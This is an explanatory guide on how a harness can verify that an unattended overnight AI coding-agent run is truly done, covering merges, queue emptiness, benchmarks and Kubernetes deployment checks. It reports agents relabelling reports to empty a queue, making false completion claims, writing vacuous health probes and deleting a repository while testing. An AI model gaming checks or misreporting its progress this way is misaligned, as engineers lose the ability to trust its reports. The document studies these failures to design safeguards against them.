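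The review rate also depends on how a review is defined. Amplifying counts a reviewer who is neither a bot nor the pull request's author, so a colleague who clicks "approve" without reading anything counts. A developer who runs an agent on her own computer may not count, even if she reads every line before merging, because the pull request can carry her name. Amplifying interprets a high merge rate with a low review rate as agents merging their own work, but the figures could also come from developers merging work they have read.

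The median time to merge was 11 minutes for OpenAI Codex, 25 minutes for Claude Code and 4.3 hours for Cursor. A reviewer can read a small change carefully in a short time, so these times are weak evidence of how much anybody read.

These statistics end at the merge, so they cannot show whether teams later reverted unreviewed changes more often than reviewed ones. That comparison would be much better evidence of the value of a review than the 44.3 percent is. A team could make the comparison for its own repository, but a reverted pull request still has a date in `merged_at`, so the team would have to search the main branch's history for commits that undo earlier ones.

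### Whether an unattended run should aim for a merge

The argument for using a merge as the completion criterion is that someone other than the agent has to decide whether to accept the work. A confident message from the agent doesn't count as approval, and METR's results suggest that maintainers catch faults that tests miss. A merge also leaves a record on GitHub that a program can check without reading the agent's transcript.

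The drawback of requiring a merge is that the run has to wait for people. If the reviewer goes to bed at eleven and the agent finishes at two, the agent can do nothing useful for the next six hours except respond to other people's merges. Any approval also meets the requirement, including one from a reviewer who has stopped reading. Dotta (2026), in *What Does Done Even Mean?*, warns that sign-off can become a ritual when agents produce more work than people can check. Dotta created Paperclip, a platform for coordinating agents, and the warning comes from a conference talk, not a measurement.

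The repository's settings determine whether a merge requires a decision by someone other than the agent. If the rules require another person's approval and the agent cannot bypass them, a merge adds that person's judgment to the test results. If auto-merge requires only passing checks, a merge is no better evidence of quality than the checks themselves. An engineer may still choose this setup for small, easily reversed changes, but she then relies entirely on the checks.

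The alternative is to end the run at "ready for review". The pull request is open and points to the tested commit, it has no conflicts with the main branch, every required check has succeeded, and the harness has asked a named person to review it. Dotta recommends replacing a single "done" flag with a record that keeps evidence, approval and ownership separate. Evidence supports the claim that the work meets its standard. Approval comes from somebody with the authority to accept it, and the owner is whoever has to act next. For the Oslo fix, the harness might write:

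```yaml
claim: ready for review; not merged
artifact: pull request 812, commit 4f2a9c1
evidence:
  - required checks succeeded on 4f2a9c1 (CI service, 02:14)
  - protected postcode tests passed on 4f2a9c1 (harness, 02:16)
approval: pending, from Ingrid
next_action: Ingrid reviews the change
remaining_risk:
  - not tested with anything merged after 02:10
  - not deployed
```

The run is done if the contract's end state was "ready for review", but it has stalled waiting for Ingrid if the end state was "merged", as the engineer originally asked. The engineer has to choose the end state before she goes to bed, or the agent can finish early by choosing the easier one.

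Work still piles up overnight when tasks end at "ready for review". If agents open 30 pull requests a night and Ingrid can read ten properly, the other 20 will either wait or get a careless approval. The harness can limit this by starting no new task while more than ten are waiting for her. It can also turn on auto-merge for the Oslo fix before the agent's run ends, so that Ingrid's approval at eight starts the merge without another agent session. A scheduled script then has to run the merge check and tell the engineer the result, since the agent's run ended six hours earlier.

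## When a queue or backlog counts as empty

When an agent is told to work until the queue is empty, ending the run at a count of zero can leave items unresolved. Another agent may have taken an item, the queue software may have moved it to a list of failures, or the agent may have closed it just to remove it from the count. The count may also be out of date, and new items can arrive a minute after it is taken.

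### 46 reports and an empty queue

Suppose the online shop has 40 open bug reports at 23:00, and customers send six more during the night. The agents' queue is a saved search for open reports that carry the label `bug` and have nobody assigned to them. At 06:00 the search finds nothing. The harness has kept its own list of every report, which gives a different picture:

| What happened to the report | Number | Resolved? |
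|---|---|---|
| Fixed, and the fix verified | 34 | Yes |
| Rejected, for a reason that the contract allows | 5 | Yes |
| Set aside after repeated failure | 3 | No |
| In progress | 2 | No |
| Relabelled by the agent | 2 | No |
| Still waiting in the queue | 0 | |

Seven of the 46 reports are unresolved, and the search misses all of them. The two in progress have an agent assigned, the three failures are on a separate list, and the agent changed the label on the other two from `bug` to `question`.

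The harness can find the relabelled reports by checking whether this equation balances:

reports at the start + arrivals = fixed + rejected + set aside + in progress + waiting

The left side is 46 and the right side is 44, because `question` is not an outcome that the contract recognizes. Two reports have left the queue without a recognized outcome, and somebody has to look at them, even if the agent had a good reason for the new label. A balanced equation shows only that every report is accounted for. For the run to count as done, the last three numbers must also be zero.

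As with the copied orders, matching totals can hide one loss and one duplicate, so the harness should compare identifiers:

```python
entered = reports_at_start | arrivals
resolved = {r for r in entered if fix_verified(r) or rejection_allowed(r)}
unresolved = entered - resolved
```

The run is done when `unresolved` is empty. The harness has to save the starting list before the agents begin, and stop if it cannot read the list, because the check would pass trivially on an empty list. It should also run `fix_verified` on the final version of the code for every report.

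The hardest part to write is `rejection_allowed`, because an agent could also clear the queue by rejecting everything. A program can test some reasons for rejection, such as that a report is a duplicate. The agent must then name another report that has been resolved by a fix, or it could close two reports as duplicates of each other. If the reason is one a program can't test, such as "this is how the shop is supposed to work", the report should stay unresolved until a person agrees.

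### A fixed list or a live queue

The engineer also has to decide whether the six arrivals are part of the job. Suppose the agents fixed five of them and the sixth is one of the two reports in progress. If the job covers only the 40 reports from 23:00, 29 are fixed, five are rejected and six are unresolved. The job is done once those six have an outcome, even if customers have sent ten more reports by then.

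A fixed list is easier to check because its completion is close to a stable property, which *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) defines as a condition that remains true once it has become true. The harness can check such a condition ten minutes late and still get the right answer. "Every report on the 23:00 list has an outcome" stays true as long as nobody reopens a report or breaks a fix, whereas "The queue is empty" can become false as soon as the next customer files a report.

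A live queue needs a cutoff. If the task covers every report received before 05:00, the list is fixed once that time passes. An agent that serves a queue permanently never finishes, but the engineer can divide its work into nightly batches and check each one. Chandy and Lamport treat long computations similarly, with the end of a particular phase being a stable property even though another phase follows.

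Waiting until the queue has been empty for five minutes gives slow counts time to update, but it is weak evidence that no more work is coming. Six reports in seven hours is an average of one every 70 minutes, and if they arrive at random, about 93 percent of five-minute periods pass without a new one.

### Idle agents and work in transit

When several agents share a queue, they can create work for each other. The harness might end the run when the queue is empty and every agent is idle. That rule fails if a task sent from one agent to another has not arrived yet.

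Computer scientists call this problem termination detection. Matocha and Camp (1998), in *A taxonomy of distributed termination detection algorithms*, trace it to two independent 1980 papers, by Francez and by Dijkstra and Scholten. They say a computation has ended when every process is waiting and no messages are in transit. Both conditions are necessary, and together they are sufficient if only a working process can send a task and a waiting process restarts only when it receives one.

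The difficulty is that no single process can see all the others, or the messages between them. Dijkstra and Scholten (1979), in the manuscript of their paper, solved this with acknowledgements that travel in the opposite direction to the tasks. Each process keeps two numbers:

- C is the number of acknowledgements it owes for tasks it has received.
- D is the number of acknowledgements that others owe it for tasks it has sent.

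A process may send its last pending acknowledgement only when it has no more tasks to send and D is zero. That acknowledgement must go to the process that first gave it work. The process that started the computation has no acknowledgements to send, so it only has to wait until its own D returns to zero.

Suppose a coordinator asks agent A to fix a bug in the shop's invoices. A finds that the email templates need a change too, sends that task to agent B, and finishes its own part, all while the queue is empty.

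| Moment | Agent A | Agent B | Acknowledgements the coordinator is waiting for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A works on the invoices | Busy | Idle | 1 |
| A has finished its part, and its task for B is in transit | Idle | Idle | 1 |
| B works on the templates | Idle | Busy | 1 |
| B has finished and acknowledged A's task | Idle | Idle | 1 |
| A has acknowledged the coordinator's task | Idle | Idle | 0 |

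A harness that checked only the queue and the agents could not distinguish the second row from the last. The coordinator can, because A cannot acknowledge the invoice task until B has acknowledged the template task.

Dijkstra and Scholten prove that the starting process will detect the end of the work within a limited number of steps, and that if its count has returned to zero, the work has ended. The proof assumes that the starting process sends out its tasks only once and that no other process begins work without receiving a task. It therefore doesn't cover a queue to which customers can add bug reports at any time. The method can show that a batch and all its follow-up tasks are finished, but not that a live queue will stay empty.

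A harness can also get a false zero from readings that were all correct. Chandy and Lamport illustrate this with a single token that two processes pass back and forth. An observer who checks the channel while the first process holds the token, then checks the processes while the token is in the channel, finds no token. Similarly, the harness might count zero bug reports in progress while one is still waiting. If an agent takes that report before the harness counts the waiting reports, the second count is also zero. Counting in the other order doesn't solve the problem, because an agent can return a report to the queue between the two counts.

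Chandy's *Termination Detection* solves this by comparing running totals. Whenever an agent becomes idle, it reports to an observer how many messages it has sent and received on each channel. The observer keeps the latest figures from every agent and declares the work finished when sent equals received on all channels. A task in transit makes its channel's sent total one higher than its received total. The harness's list of bug reports also accounts for work in transit, because a report stays on the list from arrival to outcome, wherever it goes in between.

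### Counts in Amazon SQS

Many companies keep such tasks in a message queue, such as Amazon's Simple Queue Service (SQS), where each message could hold one bug report. As AWS's *GetQueueAttributes* explains, the service gives three separate counts:

| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
| `ApproximateNumberOfMessages` | Messages that an agent could take now |
| `ApproximateNumberOfMessagesNotVisible` | Messages in flight, which an agent has received but not deleted, and whose hidden period has not run out |
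| `ApproximateNumberOfMessagesDelayed` | Messages that become available only after a set delay |

A script that reads only the first count will miss every report in progress. If the script doesn't specify which counts to return, SQS returns an empty result, which the script may misread as zero.

All three counts are approximate. SQS spreads a queue over many servers, and AWS says only that each count should usually be close to the true number. The counts may disagree for a minute or more after the last message was sent. AWS's *Confirming that an Amazon SQS queue is empty* therefore gives a stricter procedure. The engineer first stops every program that sends messages, then reads the three counts repeatedly until all have been zero for several minutes. With CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service, several readings in a row must be zero.

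AWS doesn't define "several minutes", but five readings a minute apart would be a reasonable rule for an overnight gate. Stopping the senders first matters more, because otherwise the counts can all reach zero just before the next message. Agents that create follow-up tasks are senders too, so the harness has to stop them from adding to the queue before reading the counts.

The counts can also be too high. SQS may report messages in flight for an empty queue when one of its servers is unavailable, which AWS says typically resolves within minutes. Because a nonzero count doesn't prove that work remains, the harness should wait and read the count again, up to a limit.

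An empty reply to a request for messages is weaker evidence that a queue is empty than the counts are. According to AWS's *Amazon SQS short and long polling*, a request by default queries only some of the servers and returns immediately, even if it finds nothing, so an agent that quits at the first empty reply can leave messages behind. A long poll queries all the servers, but in rare cases it can also return nothing while the queue still holds messages.

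### Hidden and failed messages

When an agent receives a message from SQS, the message stays in the queue but is hidden from other agents for a period called the visibility timeout. This lasts 30 seconds by default and 12 hours at most, according to AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout*. If the agent doesn't delete the message before the timeout ends, other agents can receive it again.

A 30-second timeout is too short for most coding work. If a bug takes 40 minutes to fix, the message reappears long before the first agent has finished, and a second agent starts on the same bug. With a 12-hour timeout, if an agent crashes at 01:00, its report stays hidden until 13:00, and an engineer who checks only the visible messages at 06:00 sees an empty queue. AWS suggests a short timeout, such as two minutes, which the program extends regularly while it is working. After a crash, the message reappears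 within about two minutes. Since SQS can still deliver a message twice, the harness should count distinct reports rather than completed deliveries.

SQS also can't check whether the work was done. An agent deletes a message to report that it has finished, so if it does this as soon as it has read the message, all three counts can be zero while the bug is still there. In an unattended run, the harness, not the agent, should delete the message, and only after the checks for that report have passed.

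Reports that keep failing can end up in a dead-letter queue, a second queue for messages that agents could not process. The engineer has to set up this queue and choose how many times agents may receive a message before SQS moves it there (the default is ten). With the 30-second timeout and enough idle agents, a report of a bug that is slow to fix could be delivered ten times in about five minutes, and SQS would move it to the dead-letter queue while the first agent was still working on it. The gate therefore has to check both queues. The three reports set aside in the shop's example would be in the dead-letter queue.

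An empty dead-letter queue doesn't prove success either, because messages expire. AWS's *Using dead-letter queues in Amazon SQS* gives the example of a message that spends one day in an ordinary queue and then moves to a dead-letter queue with a four-day retention period. For standard queues, SQS counts that period from when the message was first sent, so it deletes the message after three more days. Shortening the retention period can also delete messages already older than the new limit, so an agent with permission to change the settings could empty the queue without processing any reports. These are good reasons to keep the list of reports outside the queue and out of the agents' reach.

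### PushBench

So far the harness has done the counting. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, tested how well agents keep working until they reach a requested number of items. Their benchmark, PushBench, measures progress with this formula:

valid_countₜ = |{x ∈ Dₜ : V(x) = 1}|

Dₜ is the set of distinct items the agent has submitted by step t, and V(x) is 1 if an outside program, the verifier, accepts item x. A run is complete if and only if the verifier accepts at least N items in Dₜ, where N is the target.

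Suppose the target is 50 and the agent submits 60 items. Fifteen are repeats, and the verifier rejects five of the remaining 45, so the valid count is 40. If the agent says it has finished, that is a false completion. If it asks the user a question or ends the run without claiming success, Cai and colleagues call it premature stopping.

The benchmark has two main kinds of task. In the 36 retrieval tasks, agents search three Python projects for 10, 25, 50 or 100 files or other items that match a description. In the 24 work-unit tasks, they complete 3, 5, 10 or 20 small jobs, such as checking a column of data or repairing a file's metadata. The jobs are deliberately easy, so that a failure is more likely to come from losing track than from lack of skill. Each run has a fixed number of steps, up to 180.

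Cai and colleagues compared three controllers, the part of the harness that carries out the agent's actions:

- The standard controller does whatever the agent asks, including ending the run.
- The gated controller refuses to end the run until the valid count reaches the target.
- The tracking controller also refuses, but it remembers what the agent has done as well. In retrieval tasks it removes repeated submissions and turns a repeated search into a search of the next unseen page. In work-unit tasks it directs the agent to the next unfinished job and makes sure that it runs the checker.

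The table gives the range over three models (GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4), each running in two agent programs.

| | Standard | Gated | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval tasks solved | 3 to 31% | 3 to 47% | 69 to 78% |
| Repeats among retrieval submissions | 11 to 88% | 22 to 88% | 0% |
| Work-unit tasks solved | 0% | 0% | 25 to 50% |

Preventing an agent from stopping early did little good if it had lost track of what it had already done. In one of the two programs, GPT-4.1 mini found an average of 6.4 valid items with the standard controller and 6.6 with the gated one, because almost nine in ten of its submissions were repeats. It found 38.7 with the tracking controller. In the work-unit tasks, all 144 gated runs used up their steps without reaching the target. The agents spent the extra steps inspecting the same files again, or never submitted anything.

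The gate may still help somewhat on retrieval. It raised GPT-4.1's success rate in the other program by 8.3 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval runs from −2.8 to 22.2, so the true effect could be zero. Tracking raised the rate by 41.7 points, with an interval from 27.8 to 58.3.

### How much of the gain comes from keeping count

Cai and colleagues attribute these gains to the visible record of progress, but their breakdown suggests that the record is only part of the explanation. With GPT-4.1, the gate solved 38.9 percent of the retrieval tasks, and removing repeats did no better. Remembering which pages the agent had searched raised the rate to 44.4 percent, and combining the two added nothing. The rate reached 72.2 percent only when the controller also kept a buffer of items that had appeared in the agent's searches and submitted them, which is closer to doing part of the agent's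 job than to tracking its progress.

A target number also works better under PushBench's formula, which has no penalty for wrong submissions, than it might in a real backlog. Under the formula, an agent that submits everything it finds loses only steps, but at the shop a wrong fix can break the checkout. A target number also lets the agent choose the easiest items if there are more than it needs, which is fine for "find 50 examples" but not for "resolve these 40 reports".

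The zeros in the work-unit row have another weakness. GPT-5.4, the strongest model, had no units accepted in its 96 runs with the first two controllers. An agent with no accepted units has no count to lose track of, so it was probably failing to use the submission procedure. The same model solved 42 and 46 percent of the tasks in two systems with a general-purpose memory and no tracking controller, compared with 25 percent under the tracking controller. On retrieval, those memory systems solved 72 percent with GPT-5.4, about as many as tracking did, but at most 6 percent with GPT-4.1 mini. Weak models therefore need a special controller, though a strong model with a good memory may not.

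A small set of coding tasks gave a similar result. The two test programs solved none of the tasks with the standard or gated controller and about 40 percent with tracking. Aider, an existing coding agent, solved 92 percent with or without tracking. The largest target was five repairs, so these results are weak evidence about long lists.

Commercial coding agents still struggled with long lists. Cai and colleagues gave Claude Code (with Sonnet 4.6) and Codex CLI (with GPT-5.4) the retrieval tasks with targets of 50 and 100. Each solved seven of nine tasks at 50 and three of nine at 100. A second prompt told them to keep a checklist of accepted, rejected and repeated items, pages searched, and the number of items remaining. This changed how often the agents repeated themselves but not how many tasks they solved.

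With nine tasks per condition, a drop from seven to three could be partly chance. All four conditions show the same drop, but they share the same tasks, so the results are not independent. Better models have also come out since May. The failed runs often came close, since the average number of valid items stayed high, but an unattended run that resolves 95 of 100 reports still needs a check that identifies the remaining five.

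Despite these limits, the experiment gives engineers good reason not to rely on a gate alone. The false claims that a gate is meant to block were rare in the work-unit tasks, at about 8 of 576 runs, and most failed runs either stopped early or ran out of steps. The shop's harness could therefore give each agent one report at a time from `unresolved`, run the checks, and record the outcome before handing out the next, so the agent never has to remember which of the 46 it has done. The harness could also set a report aside after, say, three failed attempts, so that one impossible bug doesn't use up the night's budget.

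## When a deployment counts as verified

Suppose the shop lets small fixes merge overnight once their checks pass, and the Oslo fix merges at 02:20. The engineer also asked for the fix to be live, and a program can test six separate claims about whether it is.

| Claim | Evidence | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The platform accepted the request | The deployment command returns no error | Nothing may have started |
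| New instances started | The platform lists copies created after the request | They may run the wrong version, or crash |
| The intended version runs everywhere | Every copy's version endpoint returns the expected commit, and no old copies remain | The version may not work |
| It answers health checks | Every copy passes its readiness probe | Customers may be unable to order |
| Real requests succeed | A trial order with postcode 0150 goes through, and customers' requests succeed | Rarer requests may fail |
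| It stays healthy | Errors and response times stay within limits for the whole bake time | Some faults appear later, or only under heavy traffic |

Passing health checks doesn't show that the new version is running, because the old version answers them too. A version endpoint, an address on each server that returns the commit its software came from, can show which version is running. The harness also observes the new release for a period, called the bake time, before counting it as verified.

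### What a finished rollout proves

The shop runs its checkout on Kubernetes. The engineer describes the desired state, such as four copies of a certain version, in an object called a Deployment. Kubernetes then starts new copies, called pods, and removes old ones until the running system matches that state. This process is called a rollout.

The command that switches a deployment to a new image, or packaged copy of the software, prints "image updated" as soon as Kubernetes accepts the request. To check that the rollout is complete, the harness then runs `kubectl rollout status`, which waits for it to finish and exits with code 0. Kubernetes' *Deployments* defines a complete rollout as one in which every pod is up to date and available and no old pods are running.

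A script that reads the status fields directly may report on the wrong rollout, because for a moment after the request the status still describes the previous release, which is complete. Kubernetes numbers each revision of the description (`metadata.generation`) and records which revision the status refers to (`status.observedGeneration`). If `generation` is 8 and `observedGeneration` is 7, the status is out of date. According to an older Kubernetes guide hosted by CNCFStack, `kubectl rollout status` makes this comparison itself.

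Even an up-to-date status may describe a release without the fix. Kubernetes starts a rollout only if the pod template changes. The template is the part of the deployment description that names the image, so if an agent packages the fix under the name already in use, such as `checkout:latest`, and applies the same description, nothing rolls out. The status command then returns 0 because the previous rollout is complete.

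A stuck rollout can look healthy too. In an example from the Kubernetes documentation, someone mistypes the image name for a Deployment of three pods. Kubernetes creates one new pod, which cannot download its image, and keeps the three old ones. The `Available` and `Progressing` conditions are both `True`, and customers notice nothing because the old pods still serve them.

The progress deadline exposes this after a set time, such as ten minutes. `Progressing` becomes `False`, and `kubectl rollout status` exits with code 1. Kubernetes takes no other action and ignores the deadline while a rollout is paused, so the harness also needs its own time limit. The reference for OKD, a distribution of Kubernetes, adds that the controller keeps processing a rollout that has missed its deadline. A version that the harness has recorded as failed could therefore still go live an hour later.

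After a rollout completes, `Progressing` stays `True` even if the pods start to crash, so later checks should read `Available`. By default, a pod counts as available as soon as it is ready. A rollout can therefore complete with a pod that crashes after 40 seconds, unless the engineer sets `minReadySeconds` to a longer period.

To find out which version is running, the harness can ask every pod:

```bash
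kubectl rollout status deployment/checkout --timeout=15m || exit 2
versions=$(for pod in $(kubectl get pods -l app=checkout -o name); do
  echo "$(kubectl exec "$pod" -- curl -fsS localhost:8080/version)"
done)
[ "$(sort -u <<<"$versions")" = "$release_commit" ] &&
[ "$(wc -l <<<"$versions")" -eq 4 ] || exit 2
```

The last two lines require four pods, all returning the expected commit. A single request to the shop's public address would reach only one pod. An old pod that is still shutting down makes the script fail, so the harness should retry for a few minutes. The CI service has to write the commit into the image during the build, because the check is self-attested if the agent can set the value.

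### How well agents deploy software

Kubernetes decides whether a pod is ready by sending it a request, the readiness probe. An agent that configures the deployment may also write the probe, and could point it at a page that always answers. In *FDE-Bench*, Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tried a vacuous probe as an attack on their own benchmark, and it passed the readiness stage but not the whole task. Another of their tasks uses a better rule, which allows the address `/ready` to return the success code 200 only while the service can reach its database.

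The benchmark has 136 tasks in which an agent sets up or repairs a deployment. When the agent submits its work, the grader deletes the live system and rebuilds it from the agent's files. It then checks that the build succeeds, that the service becomes ready and behaves correctly, and that the deployment matches the specification, such as the number of copies. A service the agent started by hand gets no credit, which is fair because it would disappear at the next deployment. The grader also checks that the alarms sound when it injects a fault and stay silent while the service is healthy.

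Seven models solved between 52.9 and 75.0 percent of the tasks. Readiness was the most common point of failure, accounting for 110 of 313 unsolved attempts. A failure there prevents the later tests from running, so some of those deployments may have had other faults. Each model attempted each task once, and the top model's lead over the runner-up was not statistically significant. In a case study of 25 tasks, one engineer directing Claude Sonnet 5 solved 23, while the model alone solved 18.

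In *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined how agents decide to stop. Five models had to install 51 pieces of published research software on fresh machines, and the best model solved 51.0 percent of the tasks. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent ended the run itself, often after checking a different or weaker target than the task required. One hidden test ran a short training job and checked for a file that only the published method produces, so an agent that had only imported the library would have failed.

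The prompt told agents to run a simple test, which may have encouraged weak checks. Research software also differs from a live service. *DevOps-Gym* (2026) covers more of the process, including 14 tasks that chain several stages of building and operating software, and finds that state-of-the-art systems fall short. But none of these benchmarks has real customers, so they cannot show how often an agent is right when it reports that a production release is healthy.

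### Comparing the new version with the old

A canary release sends a small share of traffic to the new version and compares the results with those of the old one. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls the part of the service with the change the canary and the rest the control. If the canary receives 5 percent of the traffic and a fault makes it fail 20 percent of its requests, the fault affects only 1 percent of all requests. An increase that small could be mistaken for normal variation, so the monitoring system has to report the canary and the control separately.

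Google advises ranking possible measures by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, and using the top few, perhaps no more than a dozen. For a web service, the best are usually failed requests and response times. Processor use is less suitable because it can rise without harming anyone. However, Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to a release tool, recommends including saturation, or how close the system is to its limits, alongside response times and errors. For an overnight release, it is safer to record saturation without using it to decide the result, since nobody is available to overrule a false alarm.

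The comparison also has to isolate the effect of the change:

- The two versions should run at the same time. A comparison of Monday's release with Sunday's traffic mixes up the change and the day.
- The measurement window should be no longer than the canary. A count of errors over the past hour can include errors from before a 30-minute canary began.
- The harness should apply a fixed limit as well as a comparison, because a bad canary can overload a shared database and make the control equally slow.

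Performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a version released overnight may pass its checks at 03:00 and slow down at noon. The engineer can extend the bake time into a busy period or require a note in the log that performance under load is untested.

General measures such as the error rate may also miss the bug the agent was supposed to fix. When the checkout form rejects an Oslo postcode, the server can still return code 200, so the error rate doesn't change. The harness therefore needs the trial order as well as the canary.

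### Success, failure and no answer

Argo Rollouts, an add-on for Kubernetes, automates these comparisons. Argo Rollouts' *Analysis & Progressive Delivery* defines three results. After a successful analysis the rollout continues, and after a failed one it aborts. An inconclusive result pauses it until a person decides. The shop might configure one measure like this:

```yaml
- name: success-rate
  interval: 5m
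  count: 12
  successCondition: len(result) > 0 && result[0] >= 0.995
  failureCondition: len(result) > 0 && result[0] < 0.995
  failureLimit: 2
```

Argo takes 12 measurements, one every five minutes, and `failureLimit` sets how many may fail. If no customers visit, the query may return an empty list, or "not a number" because it divides zero by zero. Neither the success condition nor the failure condition is then true, so the result is inconclusive and the release waits. The documentation also shows how to count missing data as a success, with a condition such as `isNaN(result) || result >= 0.95`, but at 03:00 that condition could approve a version that nobody had used.

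Several other settings allow a release to pass without good evidence:

- If Argo ends an analysis early, the analysis counts as successful unless it has already exceeded an active failure limit.
- In a blue-green release, where all traffic switches at once, a timer called `autoPromotionSeconds` can mark an unfinished analysis as successful and switch the traffic.
- A measure in dry-run mode cannot fail the release, and the pattern `.*` puts every measure in that mode.
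- An analysis step with a `count` of 0 never runs.

The agent should therefore not be able to change these settings. People can get them wrong too. One example in the documentation accepts any error rate up to 95 percent, probably because somebody copied the threshold from the success-rate check. The success-rate check beside it would catch a bad release, but the error-rate check alone would pass almost any release. The documentation also gives conflicting accounts of whether `failureLimit: 3` tolerates a third failure. The engineer can find out by releasing a deliberately broken version in a test environment.

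### How long to wait

Suppose the old version fails 0.1 percent of requests and the new one 0.3 percent. Whether the harness can detect the difference depends on how many requests each version receives:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, p is their average, and n is the number of requests to each version. z measures the difference between the error rates relative to the variation expected from chance alone. If the versions are equally good, z is above 2 or below −2 in about 5 percent of comparisons, so 2 is a common threshold.

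| Requests to each version | Errors in the old version | Errors in the new version | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 12 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 30 | 3.2 |

The formula is only approximate when there are few errors, but counting the possible splits leads to the same conclusion. If two equally good versions produce four errors between them, a split of three to one or more uneven happens 10 times in 16. With 40 errors, a split of 30 to 10 or more uneven happens about once in 450 times.

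Actual error counts vary around these averages, so the harness needs about 8,000 requests to each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The next table shows how long the canary takes to receive that many, assuming the harness compares it with an equally large group on the old version.

| Requests to the shop per minute | Share sent to the canary | Time to reach 8,000 |
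|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5% | 80 minutes |
| 200 | 5% | 13 hours |
| 20 | 5% | 5.6 days |
| 20 | 50% | 13 hours |

A bake time of 30 minutes could be ample for a large shop but almost worthless for a small one that receives few requests in that time. The contract should therefore set a minimum number of requests as well as a minimum time. The minimum time is still necessary because some faults, such as a slow memory leak, grow with time rather than traffic.

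At night, a small shop has to generate some requests itself. If the harness places one trial order a minute for an hour and all 60 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With no failures in n independent attempts, the upper limit is roughly 3/n. Sixty successes are good evidence that the Oslo bug is gone, since it affected every such order, but the test could easily miss a fault that affects one order in 300.

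Sending more synthetic requests helps only if the requests vary. Google notes that synthetic traffic can exercise most of the code but reproduces few of the states that real use creates, for example through caches and cookies. It also warns that synthetic traffic on a billing system could charge real customers. The trial orders should therefore use a test card, although this leaves the real payment route untested.

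### Looking more than once

Comparing the versions repeatedly, and aborting the first time z exceeds the threshold in either direction, makes a false alarm more likely. With ten evenly spaced comparisons of two equally good versions, the chance is about 19 percent, up from 5 percent with a single comparison. Adding measures also raises the chance. With a dozen independent measures, each compared once, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46 percent.

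Approving the release at the first look that shows no significant difference is a worse mistake, because early comparisons have too few requests to reveal one. The harness should fix the number of requests in advance and approve nothing before reaching it. It can still abort early under a stricter threshold. With ten looks, a threshold of 2.8 keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to about 5 percent at most. A version that fails 20 percent of requests would typically exceed that threshold after about 50 requests to each version, so the stricter rule doesn't delay the response to a serious fault by much.

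### Tests that damage the deployment

Testing can also break a deployment that works. In the task git-multibranch, from the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, an agent sets up a Git server that publishes two branches as web pages whenever someone pushes a change. Publishing depends on a hook, a script that Git runs after each push. The hook is stored in the server's repository directory, but Git doesn't track it, so a copy of the branches doesn't include it.

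Qwen3.7-Max attempted the task with and without an instruction to verify its work, and checked the published pages both times. Without the instruction, it reset the contents of the branches after testing, and it passed. With the instruction, it deleted the whole repository to prepare another test, which also deleted the hook. It rebuilt both, but the final integration test failed. This single pair of runs shows that verification can cause this kind of damage, but not how often it does.

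The agent tested on the same system it had to deliver and then rebuilt that system, so its earlier successful checks were not evidence that the rebuilt system worked. Zhang and colleagues used separate critics that could not change the work and told them to keep temporary tests in a scratch directory.

The shop should run destructive tests on a separate copy of the system. Even a trial order on the live shop may reserve stock or send an email to the warehouse, so the harness should label these orders, cancel them, and confirm that the stock count is correct afterwards. It should then repeat the read-only version and health checks before it records the deployment as verified.

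## When a run does not succeed: stopping, handing over and rolling back

Some overnight runs never reach a verified deployment. If the agent gets stuck, the harness has to decide when to stop and what to leave for the engineer. If the release goes live and starts turning customers away, the harness has to restore the old version, which gets harder once the new version has written data.

### When to give up

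Any rule for ending an unfinished run can stop it too late or too early.

| Rule | Too late | Too early |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on turns or attempts | A hopeless job uses all of them | The next attempt would have passed |
| Limit on time | The agent waits an hour for a server that is down | A slow test suite takes up most of the night |
| Limit on money | One long turn overshoots a limit that the harness checks only between turns | The agent reads some very large files at the start |
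| No progress | The agent edits a comment on each attempt, which looks like a change | The agent is still reading the code |
| Judged impossible | The agent keeps trying an expired password | The agent mistakes a temporary fault for a permanent one |

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) compared several stopping rules on 60 questions that required facts from more than one text. A small model drafted an answer, then criticized and revised it for six rounds. Stopping once the draft's meaning had barely changed for two rounds in a row used 38 percent fewer tokens, while always stopping after three rounds used 53 percent fewer. Neither rule detectably reduced quality. The experiment is stronger evidence that six rounds were too many than that a harness needs a sophisticated rule.

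The last draft was often not the best one. Choosing the best-scoring round for each question raised the average quality score by 0.115 on a 0-to-1 scale. Part of that gain is luck, because the method picks the highest of several noisy scores. Even so, a harness should save both the latest version and the one that passed the most checks.

For coding, the checks can also measure progress. Bhardwaj and colleagues measure it from the gate's evidence, such as the number of records that still lack a checksum, and ignore the agent's account. A run stops after w attempts in a row without progress, or after m attempts in total, so if the last progress came on attempt j, the run ends after at most min(m, w + j) attempts. With m = 10 and w = 3, an agent that makes no progress stops after three attempts, and one that last made progress on its fourth stops after seven. Their tests matched the formula,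 but they used a scripted worker, so they checked the harness's arithmetic and not how real agents get stuck.

This rule suits jobs with many small parts. The Oslo bug has only two failing tests, so the count can improve at most twice. An agent that is slowly narrowing down the cause would show no progress, so the engineer should allow a longer window for such a job.

The evaluator in Claude Code's `/goal` can return a verdict of "impossible", which needs its own evidence. If the agent reports that the hosting service refuses its credentials, the harness can send one request and record the refusal. If the harness can't confirm the reason, it should log a stall and attach the agent's explanation.

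Bhardwaj and colleagues also reserve part of the budget so that the agent can still leave notes when a run reaches its limit. With a three-hour limit and a ten-minute reserve, the agent works for two hours and 50 minutes, then has ten minutes to write up its progress. Their harness never interrupts a check, even past the limit, because an unfinished check doesn't produce a pass or fail result.

### Why four steps can take 36 attempts

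Suppose a job has four steps, each limited to three attempts: write a database migration, change the code, release it and update the documentation. If no step is restarted, the job takes at most 12 attempts. But the release may fail because the migration was wrong. The harness built by Bhardwaj and colleagues can therefore send the work back from a failed step to an earlier one, which they call a repair. Each restarted step gets its three attempts back, since otherwise it could not run again.

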